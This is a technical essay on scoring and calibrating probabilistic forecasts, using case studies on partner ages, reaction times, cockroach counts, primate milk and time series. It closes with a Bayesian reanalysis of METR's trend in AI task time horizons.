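### Where the score and the QQ error disagree

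In 32 of the 36 subsets, the sinh-arcsinh has the smallest QQ error outright. The four exceptions are all groups of men, two of them in South Africa. For those two, the table gives each form's difference in score from the sinh-arcsinh, with se_diff in brackets.

| Form | Men 20–24: score difference | QQ error | Men 30–34: score difference | QQ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinh-arcsinh | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.29 |
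| Skew normal | −71.8 (17.1) | 0.25 | −56.2 (14.1) | 0.43 |
| Normal | −75.8 (16.9) | 0.22 | −84.6 (14.7) | 0.46 |
| Beta | −117.5 (23.2) | 0.22 | −70.8 (16.5) | 0.37 |
| Gamma | −272.1 (43.5) | 0.29 | −118.3 (35.1) | 0.27 |

Among men aged 30–34, the gamma ranks last by score and first by QQ error. Among men aged 20–24, the normal and the beta have slightly smaller QQ errors than the winner but trail it in score by 76 and 117, respectively. The other two exceptions are in Zimbabwe. Among men aged 35–39 there, the gamma has the smallest QQ error (0.24 against 0.27) and trails in score by 35.6, with a standard error of 12.5. Among men aged 25–29, the beta has the same QQ error as the sinh-arcsinh, 0.40, and trails in score by 174.

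Wolock and colleagues do not discuss these cases. As in the earlier example with 1 percent wild draws, the most likely explanation is that the forms differ mostly in the outer tenths of the data, which the decile QQ error does not measure.

Very few records would be enough to cause the gap. If a form lost the same amount on each of $k$ records and matched the winner on all the others, its total loss $D$ would have a standard error of about $D/\sqrt k$. For the gamma among men aged 30–34, $(118.3/35.1)^2$ is about 11, so losing about 10 units on each of 11 records would reproduce both figures. The normal in the earlier example lost a similar amount, 9.3, on a partner 30 years from the center. Real losses would be less uniform, and many records probably contribute small amounts as well. But the subset appears to contain about 3,000 partnerships, judging by its total score, and a dozen extreme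 ones among them would not noticeably move the deciles.

The kurtosis of the data also fits this account. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 3 for a normal distribution and around 100 in some of the groups that Wolock and colleagues plotted, which requires a few records very far from the mean.

The team also subtracted the ages of men's partners from 150 before fitting the gamma, which made it nearly normal. A gamma's skewness is twice its standard deviation divided by its mean. If men's partners average 27 years with a standard deviation of 5, the subtracted ages have a mean of 123, and the gamma has a skewness of only 0.08. Its slightly longer tail is towards younger partners, so it would do worst on a man whose partner is much older than he is. But the normal could be fitted to log-ages, which lengthens the tail on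 the older side.

Rounding is probably a second reason for the disagreements. The surveys appear to record partners' ages in whole years, so the deciles of the data are whole numbers, while the deciles of a smooth forecast can fall anywhere. Even a perfect forecast would miss each decile by up to half a year, and misses spread evenly over that range have a root-mean-square size of $1/\sqrt{12} = 0.29$ years. QQ errors of 0.22, 0.27 and 0.29 are about what rounding alone would produce. The gamma's 0.02-year advantage over the sinh-arcsinh among men aged 30–34 is therefore not evidence that its deciles are better.

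In these groups, the log score distinguishes between forms whose QQ errors are too similar to separate them. For the South African men aged 30–34, the gamma would still give a good range for the middle 80 percent of partners' ages, but it would be a poor choice for estimating how often these men have partners in their fifties.

### A tie in the smallest subset

The exception to the 35 wins is the group of 170 Haitian men aged 20–24, where the skew normal scored −468.98 and the sinh-arcsinh −469.60. The difference of 0.62 has a standard error of 1.12 and a p_worse of 0.71. It is far below the rule-of-thumb limit of 4, so the two forms predict about equally well. Their QQ errors, 0.43 and 0.41, are also indistinguishable in a sample of this size. The normal scored 6.3 lower than the skew normal, with a standard error of 4.3, so the evidence that it predicts worse is suggestive at most.

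This tie does not mean that the partner ages of young Haitian men have lighter tails than those of other groups. Among Haitian men aged 25–29, the sinh-arcsinh led by 4.4 on what were probably about 500 records. At the same rate, 170 records would give a lead of 1.5, which one extra parameter and ordinary sampling variation could easily hide. Wolock and colleagues similarly note that the sinh-arcsinh was not significantly worse even in their smallest subset, and acknowledge that they did not test how much data the method needs.

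### Letting all four parameters vary with age

Fitting each age group separately produces a jump at every boundary and wastes what neighboring groups have in common. In a second experiment, Wolock and colleagues fitted one sinh-arcsinh regression to each whole survey, with respondents aged 15 to 64 and the log-ratio of ages as the outcome. An ordinary regression lets only the center of the distribution depend on the respondent. A distributional regression lets the scale, skewness and tail weight depend on the respondent as well. They compared five versions:

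- **Conventional**: the location depends on age, sex and their interaction, and the other three parameters are constant.
- **Distributional 1**: the other three parameters also depend on age and sex, with no interaction.
- **Distributional 2**: all four parameters depend on age, sex and their interaction.
- **Distributional 3**: the location follows a separate spline over age for each sex, and the other parameters are as in Distributional 2.
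- **Distributional 4**: all four parameters follow separate splines.

The table gives the difference in elpd_loo from the best model in each survey, and the QQ error in years.

| Model | South Africa: score difference | QQ error | Haiti: score difference | QQ error | Zimbabwe: score difference | QQ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | −3,152.7 | 1.30 | −429.8 | 1.33 | −3,504.9 | 2.05 |
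| Distributional 1 | −1,506.7 | 1.15 | −66.8 | 0.98 | −1,323.7 | 1.89 |
| Distributional 2 | −1,047.1 | 1.21 | −68.8 | 0.99 | −1,044.1 | 1.80 |
| Distributional 3 | −307.8 | 0.93 | −10.9 | 0.91 | −202.4 | 1.34 |
| Distributional 4 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 1.04 |

The most flexible model had the best score and the smallest QQ error in all three surveys. Its lead over Distributional 3 was more than nine standard errors in South Africa and Zimbabwe. In Haiti it was only 10.9, with a standard error of 6.5. The largest single improvement came from the first step away from conventional regression: 1,646 in South Africa, 2,181 in Zimbabwe and 363 in Haiti. (The article's text gives 361 for Haiti, which is the gain for Distributional 2.)

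That step mattered so much because a single skewness value for both sexes had averaged out two opposite skews. The conventional model estimated an $\epsilon$ of −0.05 for everyone in South Africa, which is close to symmetric. When the team let it vary, the estimate at age 15 was −0.26 for girls and 0.11 for boys. In their sign convention, this means a longer tail towards older partners for girls and towards younger partners for boys. The scale also changed with age. For men, it rose from 0.05 at age 15 to 0.11 at 37 and fell back to 0.05 at 64. The tail-weight parameter stayed below 1 for both sexes at every age in all three surveys, so the tails were always heavier than the normal's.

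The two measures also disagree in South Africa, where adding the interactions in Distributional 2 raised the score by 460 but increased the QQ error from 1.15 to 1.21 years. Both models are off by more than a year at a typical decile, so both visibly misfit the middle of the distribution. The splines in the later models correct much of this.

The survey has no respondents aged 50 to 64 in Haiti, so the curves for those ages are extrapolated. Neither elpd_loo nor the QQ error can test them.

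### Negative and positive totals

The best regression for South Africa has a total of +55,842, while every total in the comparison of the five forms is negative, because the two sets of scores use different units. The form comparison uses densities per year of age. The regressions all use the log-ratio, and Wolock and colleagues report their scores per unit of log-ratio, without converting them to the per-year scale.

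The Jacobian of the log-ratio is $1/p$ for a partner of age $p$, so the log score per unit of log-ratio is higher than the score per year by $\log p$. For a partner aged 28, the difference is 3.33. The 170 Haitian men averaged about −2.8 per record on the scale of years, so adding that much would make a typical score positive. The 77,619 South African partnerships average +0.72 per record on the log-ratio scale, and converting their total to years would subtract about 260,000, leaving it near −200,000.

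The conversion would cancel in any comparison between the regressions, but the published totals don't show whether one regression for the whole survey predicts as well as separate fits to each group. The QQ errors hint that it does not, since they are 0.66 to 1.04 years for the best regression and 0.36 to 0.44 for the separate sinh-arcsinh fits. However, the regressions also cover ages 15–19 and 50–64, which may be harder to fit, so some of this gap may not come from pooling. A direct test would compare total log scores, in years, on the same records under both approaches.

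### Possible weaknesses in the design

The models treat every partnership record as independent, although the South African survey has 2.2 partnerships per respondent, the Zimbabwean survey has 2.3, and a couple interviewed in several rounds can appear several times. Adam Akullian, a reviewer, raised this "pseudo replication", and Wolock and colleagues agreed that it might make their estimates look more certain than they are.

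The tables allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If every respondent had 2.2 or 2.3 partnerships and the score differences were identical within a person, the correct standard error would be about 1.5 times the published one. Applying that factor to South Africa and Zimbabwe, but not to Haiti, where respondents average one partnership each, would reduce the 29 clear wins to 27. Doubling the standard errors instead would leave 21, including all 12 groups of South African and Zimbabwean women. The worst-case factor is above 1.5 because the number of partnerships varies between people, but respondents also move between age groups, so there are probably fewer repeats within a subset than in the survey as a whole. The overall winner seems safe, but the individual standard errors are too small by an unknown amount.

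Three of the forms were fitted four ways to each subset, and the score used to compare the forms also chose the best transformation. If the four candidates are equally good, luck alone raises the best score by roughly 1.15 standard deviations of the differences between them, which is trivial beside leads in the hundreds. It might matter in Haiti, where several leads are between 4 and 5, although the sinh-arcsinh and its nearest rival usually had the same number of candidates. A bigger problem is that the gamma and the beta were fitted only one way. Plain age was the best choice for the normal in only 3 of the 36 subsets, so some of the normal's lead over the gamma comes from the transformation rather than the form.

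Respondents prefer round numbers. The South African questionnaire asks how many years older or younger a partner is, so the answers pile up at gaps of 5, 10 and 15 years, a pattern demographers call heaping. Women aged 24, for example, reported far more 29-year-old partners than the counts at neighbouring ages would suggest. A distributional form with a sharp peak could score better by placing the peak on a heap, without fitting the real distribution of ages any better.

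To check this, Wolock and colleagues built a version of the South African data without the heaps. For each sex and age of respondent, they fitted a smooth curve to the counts at gaps that are not multiples of five. Wherever the count at a multiple of five was above the curve, they moved the excess at random to ages within two years, in proportion to how common those ages were. Then they repeated the analysis.

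The sinh-arcsinh again had the best score in all 12 South African subsets, and its lead over the second-best form grew in every one. Among women aged 20–24, the lead rose from 305 to 386. Heaping had therefore masked part of its advantage. Score and QQ error still disagreed among men aged 30–34, where the gamma had the worst score, 145 behind the sinh-arcsinh, but the smallest QQ error, at 0.27 against 0.37. The best form in the regressions was also unchanged.

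The team says it cannot validate the method and needs only a plausible version of the data without heaps. But moving the excess along a smooth curve makes the data easier for smooth forms to fit, which may account for some of the larger leads. The team did not repeat the check for Haiti or Zimbabwe, where people may round differently.

Wolock and colleagues computed the QQ error on the same records they used to fit each model, and gave no interval for it. Reusing the data adds little bias, because each model has at most four parameters and there are usually thousands of records. Sampling variation should produce an error of about 0.08 years in a subset of 3,000 records with a standard deviation of 5 years, judging by the earlier simulation of a fitted normal. Differences as large as the one between survey averages of 0.36 and 0.77 therefore cannot be sampling noise. Differences of a few hundredths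 between forms in a single subset could easily be noise, even before allowing for rounding.

Adding the 1st and 99th percentiles would have made the QQ error far more informative here. In a subset of 3,000, 30 records lie beyond each percentile, enough to estimate it roughly. These percentiles would probably have shown, in years of age, the gamma's failure among men aged 30–34. Epidemiologists can interpret an error in years more easily than 118 units of log score.

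## Three smaller data sets where scoring and checking were combined

Wolock and colleagues scored a fixed list of distributional forms. In case studies published in 2025 and revised in May 2026, Vehtari and Bockting also used calibration plots to help decide which models to add to the list. The three data sets contain 144 reaction times, 262 cockroach counts, and the energy content of milk from 17 primate species. The original case studies are in the paper by Sivula and colleagues, and Vehtari and Bockting's version adds more model checking.

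### Reaction times after short nights

Eighteen people slept three hours a night for a week while researchers recorded their average reaction time each day in milliseconds. Vehtari and Bockting fitted three models with normal errors. The first has one straight line through time for everybody, the second gives each person their own level but a common slope, and the third gives each person their own level and slope, so some people can slow down faster than others. The study's design calls for individual slopes, and they compared the models to see how much they could learn about those slopes from the data.

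Pareto k exceeded 0.7 for three readings in the individual-slopes model and for one in the common-slope model. Refitting without those readings changed the individual-slopes model's lead over the common-slope model in leave-one-out log predictive density only from 14.7 to 14, with a standard error of 9.7. The estimated probability that the common-slope model predicts worse (p_worse) was 0.92. The single-line model trailed the individual-slopes model by 78, with a standard error of 21.

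The LOO-PIT plots gave the opposite ranking. The single line had the worst score but looked reasonably calibrated. The model with individual slopes had the best score, but its curve was clearly S-shaped, which means its forecasts were too wide. Two readings lay far from anything the models predicted, and fitting them with a normal distribution required a larger standard deviation for everyone. The single line presumably avoided this problem because its forecasts already had to be wide enough to cover the differences between people.

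Replacing the normal errors with Student-t errors improved the plots and raised the score of the individual-slopes model by 41 (13). It also changed the comparison between the three ways of modeling people. The table gives the lead of the individual-slopes model, with se_diff in brackets.

| Lead of individual slopes over | Normal errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|
| Individual levels, common slope | 14 (9.7) | 45 (8.6) |
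| One line for everybody | 78 (21) | 119 (16) |

The error distribution matters here because the log score measures a forecast's error relative to the forecast's width. Suppose a common slope puts a typical forecast 10 milliseconds off center and individual slopes remove that error. For normal forecasts with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gain in log score is $10^2/(2\sigma^2)$ per reading. Over 144 readings, the gain is about 12 if outliers have inflated $\sigma$ to 25 milliseconds, and 32 if $\sigma$ is 15.

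Outliers also add noise to the comparison. Under normal errors, individual slopes did better on almost every reading, but a couple of readings had very large differences. The square of se_diff is about 94, and a single reading with a difference 7 away from the average would account for about half of that. Under Student-t errors, no single reading had such a large effect.

Neither standard error accounts for the readings being grouped, eight to a person. If the differences were identical within a person, the correct standard error would be $\sqrt8 \approx 2.8$ times larger, and the p_worse of the common slope under Student-t errors would be 0.97 instead of nearly 1. Even in this worst case, individual slopes would still be the sensible choice. Leaving out single readings also does not test how well any of the models would predict a new person.

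Vehtari and Bockting continued with the Student-t model with individual slopes. Reactions slowed so much that every model led to the same main conclusion, but the estimated variation between people was larger under the Student-t model.

### Cockroach counts

The cockroach data come from an experiment on pest control in city apartments. The outcome is the number of cockroaches caught in traps, and the predictors are the square root of the count before the experiment, whether the apartment received the treatment, and whether the building was only for elderly residents. The models also adjust for the number of days the traps were out. (The textbook that introduced the data describes 264 apartments, but the data file has 262.) Vehtari (2017), in *Roaches cross-validation model checking and comparison*, a notebook revised in March 2026, analyzes the same data in more detail. The traps caught nothing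 in about 36 percent of the apartments and more than 100 cockroaches in a few. (The notebook gives 64 percent as the share of zeros, but that is the share of apartments with at least one cockroach.)

A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so if an apartment's expected count is 25, the standard deviation is 5. The negative binomial has an extra parameter that allows more spread. The zero-inflated negative binomial adds a separate regression for the probability of an extra zero. The table gives each model's elpd_diff relative to the best model, with se_diff in brackets, and the effective number of parameters described earlier.

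| Model | elpd_diff | Actual parameters | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 0 | 9 | 10.2 |
| Negative binomial | −23 (6.9) | 5 | 8.5 |
| Poisson | −4,635 (686) | 4 | 274 |

The last column gives a quick check on a model. Removing one apartment should hardly change a four-parameter fit, so the Poisson model's value of 274 indicates that it is badly misspecified. Its simulated counts also look nothing like the real ones.

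To show the effect of ignoring these signs, Vehtari uses the Poisson model to assess which predictors matter. The model without the treatment scored 216 lower than the best Poisson model, with a standard error of 228, so the comparison could not show whether the treatment helps prediction. The code for the reduced Poisson models also seems to drop the adjustment for trap days, which may account for part of the difference. Under the zero-inflated model, removing the treatment lowered the score by 8.3, with a standard error of 4.6. This difference is much smaller, but it is nearly twice its standard error, while the Poisson difference was less than its standard error. Vehtari warns that the standard error for the zero-inflated comparison is also unreliable, because it depends on a few apartments with very high counts.

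The Poisson posterior, by contrast, was too narrow, and it put the effects of both the treatment and elderly housing clearly away from zero. Under the negative binomial model, the effect of elderly housing could easily have been positive or negative. Under all three models, the treatment appeared to reduce the number of cockroaches.

### Checking the calibration of counts

Counts need different checks from reaction times. The usual plot overlays smooth density curves of the observed data and of data simulated from the model. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) show in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* that the default curve for the cockroach data puts too much probability on small counts and on impossible values between whole numbers. They recommend a rootogram, which shows how many apartments had each count alongside the range the model predicts. Its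 vertical axis has a square-root scale, so rare counts remain visible.

The PIT also needs a change, because the cumulative distribution function of a count jumps at each whole number. The standard solution is to draw the PIT value at random from the jump:

$$u = F(y-1) + v\,[F(y) - F(y-1)], \qquad v \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

If a forecast gives a probability of 0.5 to zero cockroaches and 0.2 to one, an apartment with none gets a random value between 0 and 0.5, and an apartment with one gets a random value between 0.5 and 0.7. If the forecast is right, these values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

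When many counts are zero, a large part of the PIT plot is random noise. Suppose half of the 262 apartments have a 0.6 chance of an empty trap and the other half a 0.1 chance, but the model forecasts 0.5 and 0.2 and is correct about the counts above zero. The expected PIT curve then differs from the diagonal by at most 0.03, little more than one standard error, yet the model's expected total log score is about 7.4 lower than it would be with the true probabilities.

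A reliability diagram would reveal this fault. It reduces the result for each apartment to a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the traps caught anything, and compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. In the example, about 10 percent of the apartments given a 20 percent chance of empty traps would actually have empty traps, a gap of nearly three standard errors.

Säilynoja and colleagues use the pool adjacent violators algorithm because grouping apartments into bins by predicted probability makes the diagram depend on the choice of bins. The algorithm sorts the yes-or-no outcomes by predicted probability and averages neighbors wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall. For example, the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The researchers also simulate outcomes from the model's own forecasts to draw a band that shows how much the curve would vary if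 the model were calibrated.

The plain negative binomial passed the rootogram and LOO-PIT checks, but its reliability diagram went outside the band because the model overestimated the chance of finding cockroaches in apartments that had few before the experiment. The zero-inflated model stayed mostly within the band, and its predicted probabilities covered a wider range. The two models' LOO-PIT plots looked the same, though their log scores differed by more than three standard errors. In this case the log score was more sensitive than the LOO-PIT check, and the reliability diagram showed why the scores differed.

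Calibration on the yes-or-no question is not enough either. Säilynoja and colleagues include a model that gives every apartment the same probability of having cockroaches. The model is calibrated and its bar chart matches the data exactly, but its predictions do not distinguish clean apartments from infested ones.

Finally, Vehtari and Bockting replaced the square root of the earlier count with a smooth curve estimated from the data. The score rose by 2.4 with a standard error of 3.2. This difference is too uncertain to show which version predicts better, and they concluded that either would do.

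### Primate milk

The milk data test whether primates with larger brains produce milk with more energy. Vehtari and Bockting fitted normal models with no predictors, with the neocortex's share of the brain, with the logarithm of body mass, and with both. Pareto k was low throughout, and all four LOO-PIT plots were close to uniform. The plots are weak evidence of good calibration because, with 17 species, even a poor forecast would often pass this check, and the model with no predictors passed too. The table compares the other models with the one that has both predictors.

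| Model | elpd_diff | se_diff | p_worse | p_worse with se_diff doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass only | −3.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| No predictors | −3.3 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Neocortex only | −3.7 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Vehtari and Bockting conclude that there is no practical difference between the models and recommend collecting more data. But Sivula and colleagues had reported a lead of 4.2 (2.4) over the model with no predictors, and judged it large enough to avoid the problems that arise when models make similar predictions. The data are the same, but the software and priors differ. The newer code gives the neocortex coefficient a prior centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while the published 95 percent interval for this coefficient runs from 1.1 to 3.7. The newer prior therefore pulls the coefficient towards zero, which probably explains the smaller lead. A difference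 just below the limit of 4 should be read much like one just above it.

The posterior is more informative here than the score, because the score also includes the unexplained variation of each species around its forecast. In the published analysis, the interval for body mass runs from −0.12 to −0.04, so the intervals for both predictors exclude zero. Species with a larger neocortex tend to be heavier, and the two predictors have opposite effects on milk energy, so neither is useful alone.

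In *To select or not to select?* (2026), a blog post about a new preprint, Vehtari reports that whether you need to choose a simpler model can depend on the priors. With sensible priors, selection can be unnecessary or even make predictions worse in small samples. The study supports keeping both predictors in the milk model, but it does not settle whether the effect is real.

### Should checking come before ranking?

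The case studies suggest checking the computation first, then checking calibration, comparing the scores, and checking the winning model. Computation has to come first because PSIS supplies both the scores and the LOO-PIT values. In an example from Vehtari, a Poisson model with a separate intercept for each apartment had Pareto k above 0.7 for 202 of the 262 apartments, a sign that PSIS was unreliable. Its PSIS score was 275 higher than the negative binomial's (standard error 18.5), but in ten-fold cross-validation, which refits the model, the lead was 1.7 (standard error 6.5). The LOO-PIT plot also showed miscalibration, but only because PSIS had failed. The problem disappeared when Vehtari integrated over the intercepts numerically.

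It is less clear whether calibration should come before comparison. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) credits Murphy and Wilks (1998) with the view that forecasters should worry about sharpness only once their forecasts are calibrated. Sivula and colleagues similarly advise checking and improving models before comparing them.

The opposite view is that a proper score already rewards calibration, so separate checks can only diagnose. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, describes a scoring rule as a single criterion for both calibration and sharpness. For the log score this is easy to show. Let $G_F$, with density $g_F$, be the distribution of the outcomes on the occasions when the forecaster issues $F$, with density $f$. Then

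$$-E[\log f(Y)] = E[\mathrm{KL}(G_F \,\|\, F)] + E[H(G_F)], \qquad H(G_F) = -\int g_F \log g_F\,dy .$$

The KL term measures how much miscalibration worsens the score, and the entropy $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains after miscalibration is corrected. If $G_F = F$ for every forecast, a condition called autocalibration, the KL term is zero and the score depends only on sharpness. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) reports that Tsyplakov proved the principle of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration in 2011, after defining calibration more precisely. Uniform PIT values are a weaker condition than autocalibration. In the earlier example with rainy and dry days, the forecaster had uniform PIT values and was sharper than the truth, but was not autocalibrated.

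The sleep data support this objection to using calibration as a filter. A forecaster who first discarded every model that failed the LOO-PIT check would have kept the single-line model and thrown out the one with individual slopes, which scored 78 higher. A forecaster who fitted all six models at the start and chose by score alone would have picked the Student-t model with individual slopes.

But the forecaster did not start with six models. The S-shaped plot and the outliers gave a reason to try Student-t errors, just as the reliability diagram gave a reason to try zero inflation. Scores only compare models that have already been fitted, and the total score does not show how much of a model's loss comes from miscalibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) makes the related point that a complex model can score well through accuracy despite poor calibration. In small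 samples, a better-calibrated model form can also make the comparison more precise, as it did for individual slopes.

It therefore makes sense to check calibration early and, if a model fails, to keep it in the comparison and add a better one. The best-scoring model needs checking too, because scores only rank the models being compared. The best of Vehtari's four Poisson models had an average log score of about −20.9 per apartment, compared with −3.3 for the zero-inflated negative binomial.

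## Comparing forecasts of the future

The primates and the apartments had no particular order, so predicting each one from all the others was a fair test. In a time series, leave-one-out predicts Tuesday's value from Wednesday's as well as Monday's, but a forecaster on Monday night doesn't yet know Wednesday's value.

### Filling a gap is easier than forecasting

Suppose a series follows a first-order autoregressive process in which each value is 0.9 times the previous value plus fresh standard normal noise. The best forecast has a standard deviation of 1 for the next value and 2.15 for the value ten steps ahead. If a value is missing but both its neighbors are known, the best prediction is about half their sum, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1+0.9^2} = 0.74$.

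The table shows how much lower the expected log score per prediction is for a random walk than for the true process. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus noise, here of the same size as in the true process. Unlike the true process, which keeps drifting back to zero, a random walk has no average to return to.

| Prediction | Standard deviation, true process | Standard deviation, random walk | Loss of the random walk |
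|---|---|---|---|
| Between two neighbors | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.003 |
| One step ahead | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.026 |
| Ten steps ahead | 2.15 | 3.16 | 0.229 |

The midpoint between an observation's two neighbors is a good guess under either process, so leave-one-out barely distinguishes the two processes. Over 200 observations, the expected difference in elpd_loo is about half a unit, compared with about 5 for one-step forecasts.

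*Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) simulates a series of 2,000 points from nearly this process and concludes that leave-one-out is not effective for measuring forecasts one to ten steps ahead. It proposes leaving out a group of points along with the one to be predicted. The grouping that reproduces forecasting from the past is valid only for that model.

### Leave-future-out validation

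Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, score each forecast using only earlier data. For a series of $N$ observations, the total is

$$\mathrm{elpd\_lfo} = \sum_{i=L}^{N-M} \log p(y_{i+1},\dots,y_{i+M} \mid y_1,\dots,y_i),$$

where $M$ is the number of steps to predict and $L$ is the smallest number of observations from which the forecaster is willing to predict. Done exactly, this takes one fit for every term. Their approximation needs far fewer:

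1. Fit the model to the first $L$ observations and score its forecast of the next $M$.
2. Move forward by one observation. Instead of refitting, weight each posterior draw by the density it gave to the observations added since the last fit.
3. Smooth the weights as in PSIS-LOO and compute Pareto $k$.
4. If $k$ is at most 0.7, use the weighted draws to score the next $M$ observations. If it is higher, refit the model to everything up to this point and start the weights afresh.
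5. Repeat until fewer than $M$ observations remain.

PSIS-LOO removes an observation by dividing by its density, whereas approximate leave-future-out cross-validation adds observations by multiplying by their densities. A posterior based on less data is usually wider than the one it approximates, so its draws cover the right region. When Bürkner and colleagues instead started from a fit to the whole series and removed observations, up to 18 percent of the predictions needed a refit, compared with at most 3 percent when adding them.

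Their simulations used six processes, with and without a trend and autoregressive errors, and 100 series of 200 points for each setting. The approximation agreed closely with exact leave-future-out cross-validation. Leave-one-out overestimated the one-step score for every process that was not constant, especially those with a trend. It also overestimated the score on two real series.

| Series | Forecasts | Exact leave-future-out | Approximation | Leave-one-out | Refits |
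|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water level of Lake Huron, 1875–1972 | 78 | −93.48 | −93.62 | −88.9 | 3 |
| Cherry blossom dates in Kyoto | 727 | −2,345.7 | −2,344.9 | −2,340.3 | 6 |

The leave-one-out estimate was too high by 4.6 for the lake series and 5.4 for the cherry blossom series, or 0.06 and 0.007 per forecast. An overestimate affects the choice between two models only if it is larger for one than for the other. Bürkner and colleagues fitted one model to each series, and in the simulations it was always the true model. Their results show that leave-one-out overestimates forecast accuracy, but they don't show whether it picks the wrong model. Few field studies seem to have ranked models by leave-one-out and then checked the rankings against later outcomes, so the case against using these rankings for forecasting is mostly mathematical, as in the random-walk example.

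In leave-future-out, the early forecasts come from short records, so a flexible model scores worse on them. If $L$ is 0, the total is the log marginal likelihood, which is sensitive to the prior. Forecasts several steps ahead are also harder to approximate. For four-step forecasts of the lake, the approximation gave −412.78 and the exact method −411.41, a larger gap than for one step.

### One-step-ahead PIT

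The same forecasts can serve for a calibration check. Tesso and Vehtari describe the sequential version of the PIT, which evaluates each observation under the forecast made from its past:

$$u_t = \Pr[\,Y_t \le y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\,].$$

If the forecasts are right, $u_t$ is uniform whatever happened before, so it is independent of all earlier values. The forecaster can check uniformity with a histogram and independence with the correlation between successive values.

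The correlation between successive PIT values can reveal faults that the histogram misses. In the autoregressive series, suppose a forecaster ignores the latest value and always issues the long-run distribution, a normal with variance 5.26. The PIT values are uniform, but successive values, converted to normal quantiles, have a correlation of 0.9. The expected loss is 0.83 per observation.

Under the correct model, PIT values are independent only for forecasts one step ahead. The errors of neighboring two-step forecasts in this series have a correlation of 0.50 because the forecasts overlap. Neighboring leave-one-out errors have a correlation of −0.50, which does not weaken as the series gets longer. Tesso and Vehtari's proof that the dependence between LOO-PIT values fades in large samples assumes independent observations. The simultaneous bands described earlier assume independent PIT values,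 so they are better suited to one-step-ahead PIT values than to LOO-PIT values from a time series.

### Testing a difference in score over time

The standard error se_diff can be too small when score differences close together in time are correlated, for example because one forecast does worse than another throughout a snowy winter. The same problem can arise with several journeys by one commuter.

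The standard remedy is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. Let $d_t$ be the difference in score at time $t$, with average $\bar d$ over $T$ forecasts, and let $\gamma_j$ be the covariance between differences $j$ steps apart. The test statistic is

$$\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h}\gamma_j\right)/T}},$$

which is approximately standard normal in long series if the two forecasts have the same expected score. For $M$-step forecasts, Diebold and Mariano set $h$ to $M-1$, because the errors of optimal forecasts further apart than that do not overlap. With $h = 0$ the denominator is the ordinary standard error.

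Suppose 200 score differences average 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total lead is 16, the ordinary standard error is 7.1, and p_worse is 0.99. If the correlation between differences is 0.5 at one step and halves with each further step, the full sum of covariances is three times $\gamma_0$, so the standard error rises to 12.2 and p_worse falls to 0.90.

Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini adapted this approach to log scores in 2007. In their test, the forecaster refits each model to a moving window of fixed length, so the comparison includes the cost of estimating parameters from that much data. They also allow a weight $w(y)$ on each difference, to emphasize the tails or the center. The weights can mislead. If $g$ is the true density, the forecast $f$ with the highest expected weighted score,

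$$\int w(y)\,g(y)\log f(y)\,dy ,$$

is proportional to $w(y)g(y)$, not $g(y)$. With a weight that counts only journeys over 45 minutes, the winner is a forecast that gives shorter journeys no probability at all. A sound alternative is to use the density for outcomes in the region of interest and, for all others, the total probability that the forecast gave to outcomes outside it.

Software often leaves this correction to the user. The rOpenSci manual for an R package for panel data describes the standard error of a leave-future-out score as a crude approximation that ignores serial correlation. For $M$-step forecasts, Bürkner and colleagues suggest computing the standard error from every $M$th value. This removes the overlap between forecasts, but the scores can still be correlated if the model forecasts poorly for several months in a row.

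### When will AI systems complete tasks that take 125 years?

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50 percent success rate. Engineers are timed on a set of mostly software tasks, and AI systems attempt each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve relating each system's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses one half. On METR's chart, time horizons have grown roughly exponentially with release date.

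Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted the horizons and their trend together in one Bayesian model. The probability $p_{ij}$ that system $j$ completes task $i$ depends on the system's ability $\theta_j$ and on the task's difficulty $b_i$ and discrimination $a_i$, which is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i(\theta_j - b_i), \qquad \theta_j = f(\text{release date}_j) + u_j .$$

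Difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time, plus a random term for each task. Another random term, $u_j$, lets a system be better or worse than the trend for its date. Moss kept these parts of the model fixed and tried four shapes for the trend $f$. A straight line means exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic curve means accelerating growth, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off.

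The four shapes differed by at most about 6 in elpd_loo, and their calibration was nearly identical. The table gives the average date at which the 50 percent horizon reaches each length, with 95 percent credible intervals.

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
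| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

The dates forecast by the linear and quadratic trends differ by ten months for a task length of one month and by 31 months for 125 years, a threshold that some forecasters associate with an AI able to automate coding. The saturating trend almost never reaches either length. Each interval assumes that its own trend is right, so none includes the uncertainty about the trend's shape. Moss says the intervals would be too narrow even if the trend were right, because the model treats the human times as exact.

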